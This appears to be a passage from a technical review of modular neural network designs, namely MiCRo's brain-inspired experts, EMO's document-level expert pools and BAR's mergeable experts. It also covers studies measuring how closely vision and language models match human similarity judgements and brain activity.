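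The roles largely survived the third stage, even though there were only about 0.3% as many labelled examples as unlabelled ones. But the method depended on copying whole layers. When the researchers copied only the feedforward part, as standard mixture-of-experts models do, the experts took on their roles in the 1-billion-parameter version but not in the 3-billion-parameter one.

### Do the experts do what their names suggest?

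EPFL, the Swiss university where most of the team works, illustrates MiCRo's routing with a prompt about Emma, who wants to split a 60-franc dinner bill among three friends and knows that one of them, Jake, has lost his job and is too proud to say so. MiCRo sends the numbers to the logic expert and the words about Jake's situation to the social expert.

More systematic tests gave similar results. The first few layers sent most tokens to the language expert, whatever the subject. Later layers tended to send mathematics to the logic expert and text about emotions to the social expert. For some of these tests, GPT-5 wrote the questions from the same descriptions of the brain networks that GPT-4o had used for labelling, so the results partly show that the router had learned GPT-4o's categories.

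A more independent check used 1,000 six-word sentences that people had already rated for other purposes. The more a sentence was about someone's mental state, the more weight the router gave the social expert. It gave more weight to the world expert for sentences about objects and places. Ratings of grammar and plausibility were also related to the weight given to the language expert, but mainly in the early layers.

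Ablation showed that the roles affect what the model can do. Disabling the logic expert greatly lowered scores on two sets of mathematics problems, while disabling the social expert slightly raised them. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, removing the expert that seemed least relevant raised the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 34.7% to 39.0%.

The separation was less clear on broader tests. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, disabling the world expert also lowered scores on the social tasks. Disabling the language expert usually reduced every score to the level of guessing, a broader effect than damage to the brain's language areas has.

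The researchers also applied the three localisers from AlKhamissi's earlier study of ordinary language models. The language localiser picked out units mainly in the language expert, and the localiser for demanding thought picked out units mainly in the logic expert. The localiser for reasoning about other minds did not single out the social expert, perhaps because it compares only 10 pairs of stories.

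A user can steer MiCRo by switching experts off. With its social expert disabled, MiCRo replied coherently to a personal problem but showed little sympathy. AlKhamissi told EPFL that this works on the architecture itself, without prompting. But the evidence consists of selected replies, and a user could also ask an ordinary model to be less sympathetic. To show that the modules give better control, researchers would have to compare the two methods on many prompts.

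### Does MiCRo reason better than a dense model?

AlKhamissi and colleagues trained two controls for each base model, both on the same text as MiCRo. One was a dense model. The other had four experts and went through the same three training stages as MiCRo, but in the first stage each sentence went to a random expert, so the experts had no distinct roles.

The paper gives scores on eight tests, four of reasoning and academic knowledge and four of elementary science and common sense. Averaging the eight gives these results:

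| Base model | Dense | Four experts, random roles | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 31.6% | 31.7% | 30.7% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 38.5% | 39.0% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.5% | 38.8% | 40.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.4% | 51.1% | 52.2% |

The two Llama models did better with meaningful roles than with random ones, but better still without modules. In the two smaller models, meaningful roles gave no advantage over random ones. MiCRo did better with a fifth base model, OLMo-2-1B. It averaged 38.7% on a different set of six tests, compared with 37.7% for the dense model and 37.6% for random roles.

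According to the paper's abstract, MiCRo matches or outperforms comparable baselines on reasoning tests. This holds for only some base models and tests. For example, the 1-billion-parameter Llama version scored 31.2% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 29.7% for its dense control. The 3-billion-parameter version scored 45.4%, below its control's 48.6%.

MiCRo also has an advantage in this comparison because it stores four copies of every layer. It uses about as many parameters per token as the dense model but needs much more memory.

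Removing an expert improved some of MiCRo's scores, but part of that improvement comes from how the researchers selected the scores. For each group of tasks in MMLU and BBH, they took the best score from the full model and the versions with one expert removed. A score chosen this way can't be lower than the full model's, and it will often be higher by luck.

### Is MiCRo more human-like because of its modules?

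CogBench turns seven classic psychology experiments into written problems and scores a model's choices on ten measures of behaviour. In the 2026 version of their paper, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues compared models' scores with people's. The two MiCRo models based on Llama were closer to people on average than either of their controls. The two smaller MiCRo models were about as close to people as their controls were.

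MiCRo's training data includes hundreds of examples about irony, emotions and other people's beliefs, which could make any model behave more like a person. The controls help to separate this effect from that of the modules:

| Model | Same training text | Four experts | Phrases sorted by role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Yes | No | No |
| Random roles | Yes | Yes | No |
| MiCRo | Yes | Yes | Yes |

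The dense control was trained on the same examples but was less human-like, so the text alone doesn't explain the result. Having four experts doesn't explain it either, because the model with random roles also had four. The remaining explanation is that phrases were sorted by role.

The comparison with the dense models is more convincing than the one with random roles. Random roles damaged the Llama models' reasoning, lowering the smaller model's accuracy on GSM8K from 36.8% to 30.5%. Poor reasoning alone may make a model's choices less human-like, and the dense models did not have this problem.

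However, GPT-4o's labels are also training data about which thoughts are social and which are logical, and only MiCRo was trained on them. A dense model could be trained on them too, for example by learning to predict each phrase's label alongside the next token. If that model matched people just as closely, the match would be due to the labels and would not require modules.

The controls also don't show that the roles have to resemble brain networks, because random assignment gives an expert no consistent role. A fairer comparison would use four consistent roles with no basis in neuroscience, such as sport, cookery, law and travel. If a model trained that way scored as well on CogBench, any stable set of roles might be enough.

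Even a clear advantage on CogBench would show only that MiCRo behaves more like humans, which is indirect evidence of human-like concepts. It also wouldn't show that MiCRo developed a human-like division of labour, since the researchers supplied the division. Han and colleagues' dense models did develop a partial one without labels.

### One pool of experts for each document

The second approach, used in *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026), needs no list of roles. It relies on documents usually being about one subject. A standard mixture-of-experts model selects experts for each token separately, so a single article can use nearly all of them. EMO restricts all tokens in a document to the same pool of experts.

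The router forms the pool. Let pₜ(i) be the weight it gives expert i for token t, in a document of T tokens. The pool, D, contains the d experts with the highest average weight:

D = the d experts with the highest (1/T) Σₜ pₜ(i)

The router's weights for experts outside the pool become zero, and the remaining weights are rescaled to add up to one:

p̂ₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / Σⱼ pₜ(j), where j runs over the experts in D

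Each token then uses the k experts with the highest rescaled weights. Suppose a document consists of the words "Treat the fever", the pool has two experts and each token uses one:

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| the | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| fever | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Experts 1 and 2 form the pool. In a standard model, "the" would go to expert 3, perhaps along with "the" from every other document. Here expert 3 is outside the pool, so "the" goes to expert 1, with a rescaled weight of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. This makes it hard to sustain an expert for definite articles, but an expert that is useful throughout medical documents can stay in their pools.

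One important training detail was the usual penalty that spreads tokens evenly over the experts. This penalty conflicts with the pools when it covers only a few documents at a time, so Wang, Bhagia and Min calculated it over a much larger set. Different documents could then use different experts while all the experts stayed in use.

The size of the pool also mattered. In an early test, a model trained only with pools of 32 experts scored 36.6% on MMLU when it used 32 experts, but 29.6% with 8 and 33.6% with all of them. When the pool size varied at random from one training document to the next, the scores were 37.0%, 33.7% and 38.1% respectively.

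### Running a quarter of the experts

The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion of them on each token. Each layer has 128 experts, of which 8 are active at a time, and one of the 128 runs on every token. The researchers trained it on 1 trillion tokens and trained a standard mixture-of-experts model of the same design on the same text.

The researchers tested whether the experts had formed usable groups. For one subject at a time, such as physics or history, they ranked the experts in each layer by the average weight the router gave them on sample questions, then deleted all but the highest-ranked. With 25% of the experts left, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the standard model lost about 10. With 12.5% left, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. A 10-point loss is severe for models of this size, which score about 42% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%.

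In one example, the models were told that Harry slept nine hours and James slept two-thirds as long, and were asked how much longer Harry slept. With only eight experts per layer, EMO correctly answered three hours, while the standard model printed "2005" repeatedly.

The choice of experts matters, because randomly chosen ones soon did no better than guessing as their number fell. A single sample question, preceded by a few worked examples, was enough to identify a group that did about as well as one chosen using the full set of samples.

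It is harder to add this structure late in training. The researchers took the standard model after its trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more with the pool rule. These are the MMLU scores:

| Experts kept in each layer | EMO | Standard model converted late |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

The converted model became partly modular for about 5% of the original training, which could make conversion attractive for models that already exist.

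These averages exclude MMLU's "other" questions, which don't belong to one subject. In a smaller experiment, groups of EMO's experts did worse on those questions than models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang, Bhagia and Min take this as a sign that each group holds only some of the model's abilities. This also makes the groups less useful in practice, because many users ask about a wide range of subjects.

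Deleting most of the model shows that the physics experts are sufficient for physics questions, but not that they are necessary. The researchers suggest that a developer could switch off the experts for gambling or adult content in a children's product, or restrict access to risky biomedical knowledge. Switching off experts would block a subject only if those experts were necessary for it. Researchers could check this by ablating one subject's experts and testing the model on every subject.

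### Topics instead of parts of speech

To see how the experts had specialised, the researchers recorded the router's weights for the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents, then grouped tokens that used similar combinations of experts into 32 clusters. In EMO, the clusters included health and wellness, US politics and elections, and film and book reviews. In the standard model, they included prepositions, proper names and definite articles.

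*EMO* (2026), an article by Ai2, the research institute that released the model, gives a text about health as an example. Nearly all of the text's tokens belong to the health cluster in EMO, whereas in the standard model the largest share belongs to a cluster for words like "the" and "your", which also contains tokens from texts on other subjects.

An AI model, Claude Code, wrote the cluster descriptions. This is reasonable for a first impression, but a short description can fit the most typical tokens and miss the rest, as happened with descriptions of single experts. A better test would be to give people or another model only the descriptions and measure how accurately they assign new tokens to clusters.

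Part of the contrast also follows from the training rule. EMO's tokens have to share experts with the rest of their document, so they are bound to cluster by document more than the standard model's do. But the rule doesn't require two documents about health to share a pool of experts. The router could have grouped documents by length, tone or source instead.

Another measurement suggests that EMO did group its experts by subject. The researchers compared the average router weights for each pair of 24 subject areas, using 20 million web documents. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of expert use, most pairs scored above 0.6 in the standard model. In EMO, most scored below 0.4, especially in later layers, and related subjects scored higher than unrelated ones. This evidence doesn't depend on Claude Code's descriptions, although people still chose the 24 areas.

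In EMO, a group of experts can be named by its topic, but a single expert can belong to the pools of many unrelated documents, and its neurons can still be polysemantic. EMO's clear topics therefore don't contradict the finding that individual experts in standard models handle scattered topics.

### What EMO loses as a full model

With all its experts available, EMO scored lower than the standard model on four of five sets of tests:

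| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests (average) | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers (average) | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang, Bhagia and Min describe this as matching the standard model. The gaps are small, and the one on GSM8K amounts to about 25 of 1,319 questions, which could be chance. The gap on written answers is less likely to be chance because those tests contain nearly 40,000 questions. When the researchers trained both kinds of model on only 130 billion tokens, EMO was again slightly behind on the same four sets and slightly ahead on MMLU. The pool rule therefore probably does lower scores, by about 1 point on average.

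The better choice depends on how much of the model a user can load. The standard model gives slightly better answers than EMO when all 14 billion parameters are loaded, but EMO gives far better answers when there is room for only a quarter of the experts.

### Fixed categories or learned ones?

MiCRo is one of several systems in which people choose the categories. Branch-Train-MiX trains a separate copy of a model on each chosen subject, then combines the copies into a mixture of experts. FlexOlmo also trains an expert for each subject, but it freezes the parts that all the experts share so that the experts work together once combined.

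Ai2, which also developed FlexOlmo, lists several drawbacks of fixed categories. Labelling the training text is expensive, and many documents don't clearly belong to one subject. The chosen subjects may also be a poor way to organise a model's knowledge. If a new kind of task appears, it may be unclear which experts should handle it. EMO doesn't need these labels, and a few sample questions are enough to find experts for a task that nobody planned for.

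A different advantage of fixed categories is that an engineer knows in advance which part to repair. In *Train separately, merge together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) trained separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, and merged them with a frozen expert from the original model. They then replaced the code expert with one trained on better data. The merged model's score on code rose by 16.5 points, and its scores in other areas hardly changed. Only the new expert and the router needed training.

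This method, called BAR, averaged 49.1 across seven kinds of test, below the 50.5 of a model retrained on everything together. Branch-Train-MiX averaged 46.7 with the same data for each subject. BAR also beat a shorter form of retraining that repeated only the later stages, which averaged 47.8. This was partly because, in a single model, late training in mathematics and code can undo earlier training in safety.

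BAR's experts are labelled by what they trained on, but the skills don't stay entirely inside them. When Morrison and colleagues applied FlexOlmo's method to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for correct answers, the model learned nothing until they unfroze the shared parts. The merged model did almost equally well with four or all five of its experts running on each token. Even with four, a mathematics question passes through at least three experts other than the mathematics expert.

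Repairing EMO's learned groups in this way is harder but may be possible. Wang, Bhagia and Min took out a group of 32 experts, trained it further on its own and put it back among the other 96. The full model improved, but it didn't do as well as the retrained group alone.

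## How much does architecture affect the match with human judgements and brain activity?

Most of the evidence so far concerns nameable concepts, or which parts of a network do which job. A network could have nameable concepts and parts with distinct jobs, and still group things differently from people. Researchers have measured similarity alignment and the match with brain activity in hundreds of networks, often to find out which design choices matter. Hardly any of these studies varied modularity, so they provide mostly indirect evidence about its effect.

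### The odd-one-out test

In the odd-one-out test, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that differs most from the other two. The choice implies that the remaining two are the most alike. This avoids asking people to rate similarity on a scale, which some might use differently from others.

A network takes the same test through its activations. Researchers compare two pictures by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if their activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

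cosine similarity = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (|x| |y|)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the activations for the two pictures, and |x| and |y| are the lengths of the two arrows. Suppose a layer describes each picture with two numbers. The first rises with how animal-like the object is, and the second with how much water surrounds it. An otter is (2, 3), a seal on a beach is (3, 1) and a kayak is (0, 2). The similarity of the otter and the seal is (2 × 3 + 3 × 1)/(3.61 × 3.16) = 0.79. The full results are:

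| Pair | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Otter and seal | 0.79 |
| Otter and kayak | 0.83 |
| Seal and kayak | 0.32 |

The otter and the kayak are the closest pair, so the network's odd one out is the seal. Most people would presumably pick the kayak, so the network gets this triplet wrong. Its score is the share of triplets where its choice matches people's.

Random guessing scores 33.3%. On THINGS, a widely used collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object, the highest achievable score is only about 67.2%, because people often disagree about which object is the odd one out, as with a knife, a table and a candelabra.

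The test also simplifies human judgement. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) points out that people's sense of similarity depends on context and can be asymmetric. Someone who has just looked at pictures of rivers might pair the otter with the kayak, whereas a network's cosine similarity for two pictures is the same in every context.

### Training mattered more than architecture

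Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, ran this test on a wide range of image networks. A network's accuracy on ImageNet barely predicted its agreement with people. The correlation was 0.099, so accuracy accounted for about 1% of the variation in agreement.

The researchers separated the possible causes by comparing networks that differed in only one respect. Networks that shared the ResNet-50 architecture but had different training objectives (the goals that the loss rewards) varied widely in how much they agreed with people. Networks with different architectures but the same objective agreed with people about equally, although their ImageNet accuracy varied a lot. The number of parameters made no visible difference. The pattern was the same in two other collections of human judgements, in which people arranged pictures on a screen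 by similarity.

Training data seemed to matter too. Networks trained on captioned pictures, or on much larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, generally matched people more closely. But many of these networks also had different objectives, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the data from that of the objectives.

Some disagreement with people comes from how a network weights its information. In the example above, doubling the first number makes the otter (4, 3), the seal (6, 1) and the kayak (0, 2). The otter's similarity is now 0.89 to the seal and 0.60 to the kayak, so the kayak becomes the odd one out. Muttenthaler and colleagues learned this kind of adjustment from people's answers and tested it on new pictures. Agreement improved substantially, reaching 60–61.5% for the best networks. Even after the adjustment, better-performing architectures and larger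 networks had no advantage.

The choice of layer can also affect such comparisons. The 2022 study mostly used layers near the output, which had matched people best in its networks. In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024) found that agreement peaked in the middle layers of three kinds of vision transformer. Before fine-tuning, agreement in the last layers was only 34.5–41.8%, and a learned adjustment raised it by 12 to 15 points. Comparing last layers could therefore make two architectures look different when they store similar information at different depths.

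### What 162 vision models have in common

The 2022 result has held up fairly well, but a more recent study shows more clearly what different networks share. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 vision models using 22,248 pictures of objects. For each model, they calculated how similar its activations were for every pair of pictures, then summarised these similarities with 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every picture a score of zero or more. One might give high scores to food, for example, and another to red things.

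The researchers called a dimension universal if a similar one appeared in many other models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with every other model, the most universal dimension scored 0.54.

Universal dimensions were much easier to name. People looked at the 64 highest-scoring pictures for each of 1,059 dimensions and judged whether the pictures had anything in common. They found no recognisable theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. About 80% of the most universal dimensions involved a kind of object or another meaningful category, sometimes combined with a visual feature such as colour.

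The more universal half of each model's dimensions also matched people's similarity judgements better, agreeing on 42% of triplets on average, compared with 37% for the less universal half. Nameable concepts and similarity alignment tended to occur together here, though in principle either can occur without the other.

This supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that different learners will arrive at the same concepts as people. But the models had mostly learned from photographs people chose to take, for tasks people find useful. The convergence was also partial, since dimensions specific to one model contributed as much to its overall pattern of similarities as universal ones did.

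Mahner and colleagues then looked for design choices that make a model's dimensions more universal:

- **Architecture:** among 64 models with the same ImageNet classification task, the kind of architecture had no significant effect. The uncertainty was large, though, and architecture could have accounted for anything from none to 29% of the variation.
- **Training data:** six models that had learned from a larger version of ImageNet were no more universal than six similar models that had learned from the standard one.
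- **Objective:** among models with the same architecture and the same pictures, the kind of task accounted for about 60% of the variation. Recognising objects and scenes gave the most universal dimensions. In other sets of models, different objectives made no significant difference.

The researchers conclude that no single design choice explains universality. This is a fair summary of the results across all 162 models, but the third comparison shows that the objective can matter a lot when the models' tasks are very different.

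These comparisons measured universality, which is only indirectly related to human-likeness. Models with more universal dimensions agreed more with people (a correlation of 0.76) and better predicted brain recordings from two macaques (0.74). Eight of nine models became more universal after extra training on human similarity judgements, which suggests that the link between universality and human-likeness is not a coincidence.

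### Comparing a network with a human brain

Brain comparisons usually rely on an encoding score:

1. Show the same pictures to a person in a brain scanner and to a network.
2. For each location in the brain, find the weighted sum of the network's activations that best predicts the response there.
3. Use those weights to predict the brain's responses to new pictures.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

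A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction. Real scores are much lower, partly because scans are noisy and many parts of the brain do little visual processing.

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, added two scores that compare the order of processing in a network and in the brain. The spatial score is higher if a network's early layers best predict activity in areas near the start of the brain's visual pathway and its late layers best predict activity in areas further along. It uses functional MRI, which shows where the brain is active by tracking blood oxygen. The temporal score is higher if early layers best predict the brain's first responses to a picture and late layers best predict its later ones. It uses magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields many times a second.

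Earlier studies had mostly compared finished networks that differed in several ways at once. Raugel and colleagues trained eight versions of one vision model, DINOv3, and changed one factor at a time:

| Factor | What varied | What stayed fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters | Pictures and training length | Encoding score rose from 0.096 to 0.107 |
| Amount of training | Snapshots of a model with 7 billion parameters | Architecture and pictures | Encoding score rose from 0.03 to 0.09 |
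| Kind of picture | Everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells | Architecture, training length and number of pictures | Everyday photographs gave the best results on all three scores |

The encoding scores are averages over many brain locations, and the best single location reached 0.45. Larger models scored consistently but only slightly higher, with about 50 times as many parameters raising the score by 0.011. Training had a much larger effect and also produced the brain-like order of processing, since the spatial and temporal scores were negative at the start.

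The match appeared first in areas that handle basic visual features and much later in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Even satellite and cell images improved all three scores, so part of a network's similarity to the brain seems to come from patterns that many kinds of images share.

The finding about size doesn't necessarily contradict the 2022 study, which measured human judgements and had less control over how its networks were trained. Neither result shows how different kinds of architecture compare on brain activity. All the DINOv3 models are vision transformers from one family, and Raugel and colleagues acknowledge that other families might behave differently.

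### Architecture matters most early in training

Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) did compare families in an earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, first posted in 2024. They trained more than 600 image networks on ImageNet or a similar collection, and on subsets with as few as one picture per category. They then compared the networks with recordings from four visual areas of primate brains, and with the mistakes primates make when recognising objects.

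Convolutional designs such as ResNet matched the brain recordings fairly well even before training. Vision transformers started lower and needed more data to catch up. The same was true of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, so convolution alone doesn't explain the higher initial scores. A recurrent network also did well with little data. With enough training, all the architectures reached similar scores.

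Gokce and Schrimpf fitted curves to predict the effect of more computation:

brain match = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

behavioural match = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, and 1 is the best possible match. The predicted brain match never exceeds 0.48. The behavioural match keeps improving, but so slowly that halving the remaining gap would take about 100,000 times as much computation. This forecast extends far beyond the networks trained in the study. It also doesn't apply to the odd-one-out test, because the behavioural match measures whether networks and people make similar mistakes, not whether they judge the same things to be alike.

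A head start of this kind could come from something other than architecture. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested whether better starting weights could replace it. Networks normally start with random weights. The researchers used meta-learning, which searches for weights from which a network can learn a new task quickly:

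1. Give the network a few examples of a task and let it adjust its weights once.
2. Test it on other examples of the same task.
3. Change the *starting* weights so that the adjusted network would have done better.
4. Repeat with thousands of other tasks.

Their version also learned how far to adjust each weight. They trained 430 models from four families: simple feedforward networks, convolutional networks, transformers and LSTMs (a kind of recurrent network). In one test, the networks saw five examples of each of 20 handwritten characters and had to recognise new examples. Random guessing would be correct 5% of the time.

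| Architecture | Random starting weights | Learned starting weights | Learned only from ancient alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

With suitable starting weights, the gap between the transformer and the convolutional network shrank from 62 points to 5. The architectures barely differed on a simpler task, which was to learn rules such as "red and striped".

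But architecture still mattered when the new tasks were less like the ones used to find the starting weights. When the researchers used only ancient alphabets to find those weights (last column), the convolutional network scored 5 points lower than in the second column, and the transformer scored 34 points lower. In a harder test with arithmetic, every architecture failed on tasks far outside its earlier training.

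Bencomo and colleagues measured how well networks learned, not how closely they matched people. Networks with equal scores can be very different inside, as the two networks that drew the same skull were. The study is relevant to modularity because an apparent benefit of modules might come from how well random starting weights suit a modular network. If so, a dense network with better starting weights might gain some of that benefit.

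### Language models on the odd-one-out test

Researchers can also give the odd-one-out test in words. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 language models questions such as whether a lion is more like a banjo or a car. Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 objects. The researchers used the answers to build a map in which similar objects are close together, and compared it with a map based on people's choices.

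Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, matched people significantly better than models without it. The number of parameters, which ranged from 100 million to 42 billion, had little influence. Some measures of a model's internal width predicted a better match, but the paper is inconsistent about which ones. The abstract highlights the size of the attention heads, while a figure highlights the width of the feedforward layers and of the activations passed between layers.

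These were existing models that differed in many ways at once, so the researchers could separate the factors only statistically. The advantage of instruction tuning may also come partly from the test, because a model that is bad at answering questions will give noisy answers even if its internal concepts resemble people's. Comparing activations directly would avoid this problem but would require a fair way to choose a layer from each model.

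### Specialised models and specialised brain regions

Overall scores could hide a benefit of specialisation. A model that specialises in social reasoning might better predict activity in the brain regions for social reasoning but do worse elsewhere, leaving its average score unchanged. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, tested this in six domains: sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract.

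The researchers made a specialised version of a language model for each domain, either by instructing it to focus on that domain or by fine-tuning it on relevant text. They used three base models and compared the resulting models with three collections of brain scans, from 3, 49 and 10 people who had listened to stories or read short passages. For two of the collections, they used a large database of published scans to find the brain regions associated with each domain. For the third, they matched five known brain networks to domains.

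For each region, they ranked the six versions by how much better they predicted activity inside the region than outside it. They then calculated a displacement score:

displacement = 3.5 − average rank of the matching version

The average rank by chance is 3.5. If the matching versions ranked 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 4 in their own regions, their average rank would be 2 and the displacement would be 1.5. (With five networks, the chance rank is 3.)

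Displacement was positive in all 18 combinations of the three base models, two methods and three collections of scans, and statistically significant in 12. The highest displacement was 1.56, for a prompted version of Meta's LLaMA. Overall prediction accuracy barely changed. In the largest group of people, specialising LLaMA raised accuracy across the whole brain by 0.1% with prompting and 1.0% with fine-tuning, and neither increase was statistically significant.

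The controls suggest that the content of the specialisation mattered. Versions trained on pirate English and other unusual styles differed from one another nearly four times as much as the specialised versions did, but these differences didn't fall in the expected brain regions. In seven of nine comparisons, instructing a model to focus on a domain also worked better than listing the domain's vocabulary.

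The 18 combinations share models and people, so they aren't independent, and the 18 out of 18 result is less decisive than it sounds. The researchers also chose settings such as the layer by trying several. When they ran the same search on versions with shuffled domain labels, the average displacement was still 0.31, compared with 0.55 for the correct labels. The difference was significant, but the search alone could produce over half of the score. The effects were also small in absolute terms, with the matching version's advantage in its own region at most 0.0065 on the correlation scale.

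Prompting worked about as well as fine-tuning, even though it doesn't change any weights. Sourati and colleagues infer that the base models already contained the relevant structure and that specialisation brought it out. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that dense models use partly separate neurons for different cognitive domains.

However, each specialised version is a whole model that the researchers ran separately, not a module within a larger model. The study therefore shows that specialised content can shift which brain regions a model predicts best, but not that dividing one model into parts would have the same effect.

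Different layers of one model can also match the brain to different degrees. *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (2026) sorted layers into two groups by the complexity of their activations. The group with simpler activations better predicted activity in the brain's language regions. These groups are modules only in a loose sense, because each layer depends on the ones before it.

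### Did any of these studies vary modularity?

None of the main studies compared modular networks with otherwise similar non-modular ones:

| Study | What varied | What the researchers held fixed | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muttenthaler and colleagues | Objective, data, architecture and size | Most other settings, in some comparisons | Human similarity judgements |
| Mahner and colleagues | Objective, data and architecture | Most other settings, in some comparisons | Shared dimensions, human judgements and macaque brains |
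| Raugel and colleagues | Size, amount of training and kind of picture | Model family, and the other factors in each comparison | Human brain activity |
| Gokce and Schrimpf | Architecture, size and amount of data | Training task, and the training method for most families | Primate brains and mistakes |
| Bencomo and colleagues | Architecture and starting weights | Tasks | Success at learning |
| Studdiford and colleagues | Many features of existing models | The questions | Human similarity judgements |
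| Sourati and colleagues | Prompt or fine-tuning text | Base model and brain scans | Activity in particular brain regions |

One related study did vary how a model's experts learn. In *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) added seven small experts, one for each of seven large brain networks, to models that process video, sound and text. Each expert was trained on questions about the scenes from the sitcom *Friends* that had most strongly engaged its network in people's brains. The researchers then adapted the experts to five unrelated tests with each of three models. The pretrained experts beat experts with random starting weights in 14 of 15 cases, by an average of 3.3 percentage points.

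But the random experts had not been trained on the practice questions, so some of the gain could come from extra training and not from the brain-based division. Both versions had seven experts, so comparing them can't show the effect of having modules. The comparison also measured accuracy, which the 2022 study found to be a poor indicator of human-likeness. The tests of MiCRo included a dense control and measured human-likeness, but only through the models' choices in psychology experiments.

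The other studies still give some reason to expect the effect of modularity to be small. If replacing convolution with attention hardly changes a network's agreement with people, dividing it into modules may not change it much either. This inference is weak, because convolution and attention are ways of combining information, and neither determines whether a network has largely independent parts. Modules could also have a temporary effect during training, as convolution did, which a test of fully trained networks would miss.

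There is also a mathematical reason why modularity need not affect these scores. Rotating a network's activation space can spread the contents of separate modules over all the neurons without changing the network's similarity alignment. The encoding score also stays the same, because the weighted sums that predict brain activity can be rotated to match. If the next layer reverses the rotation, the network's outputs don't change either. Modules can therefore improve these scores only if they change what the network learns, and not just which neurons store it.
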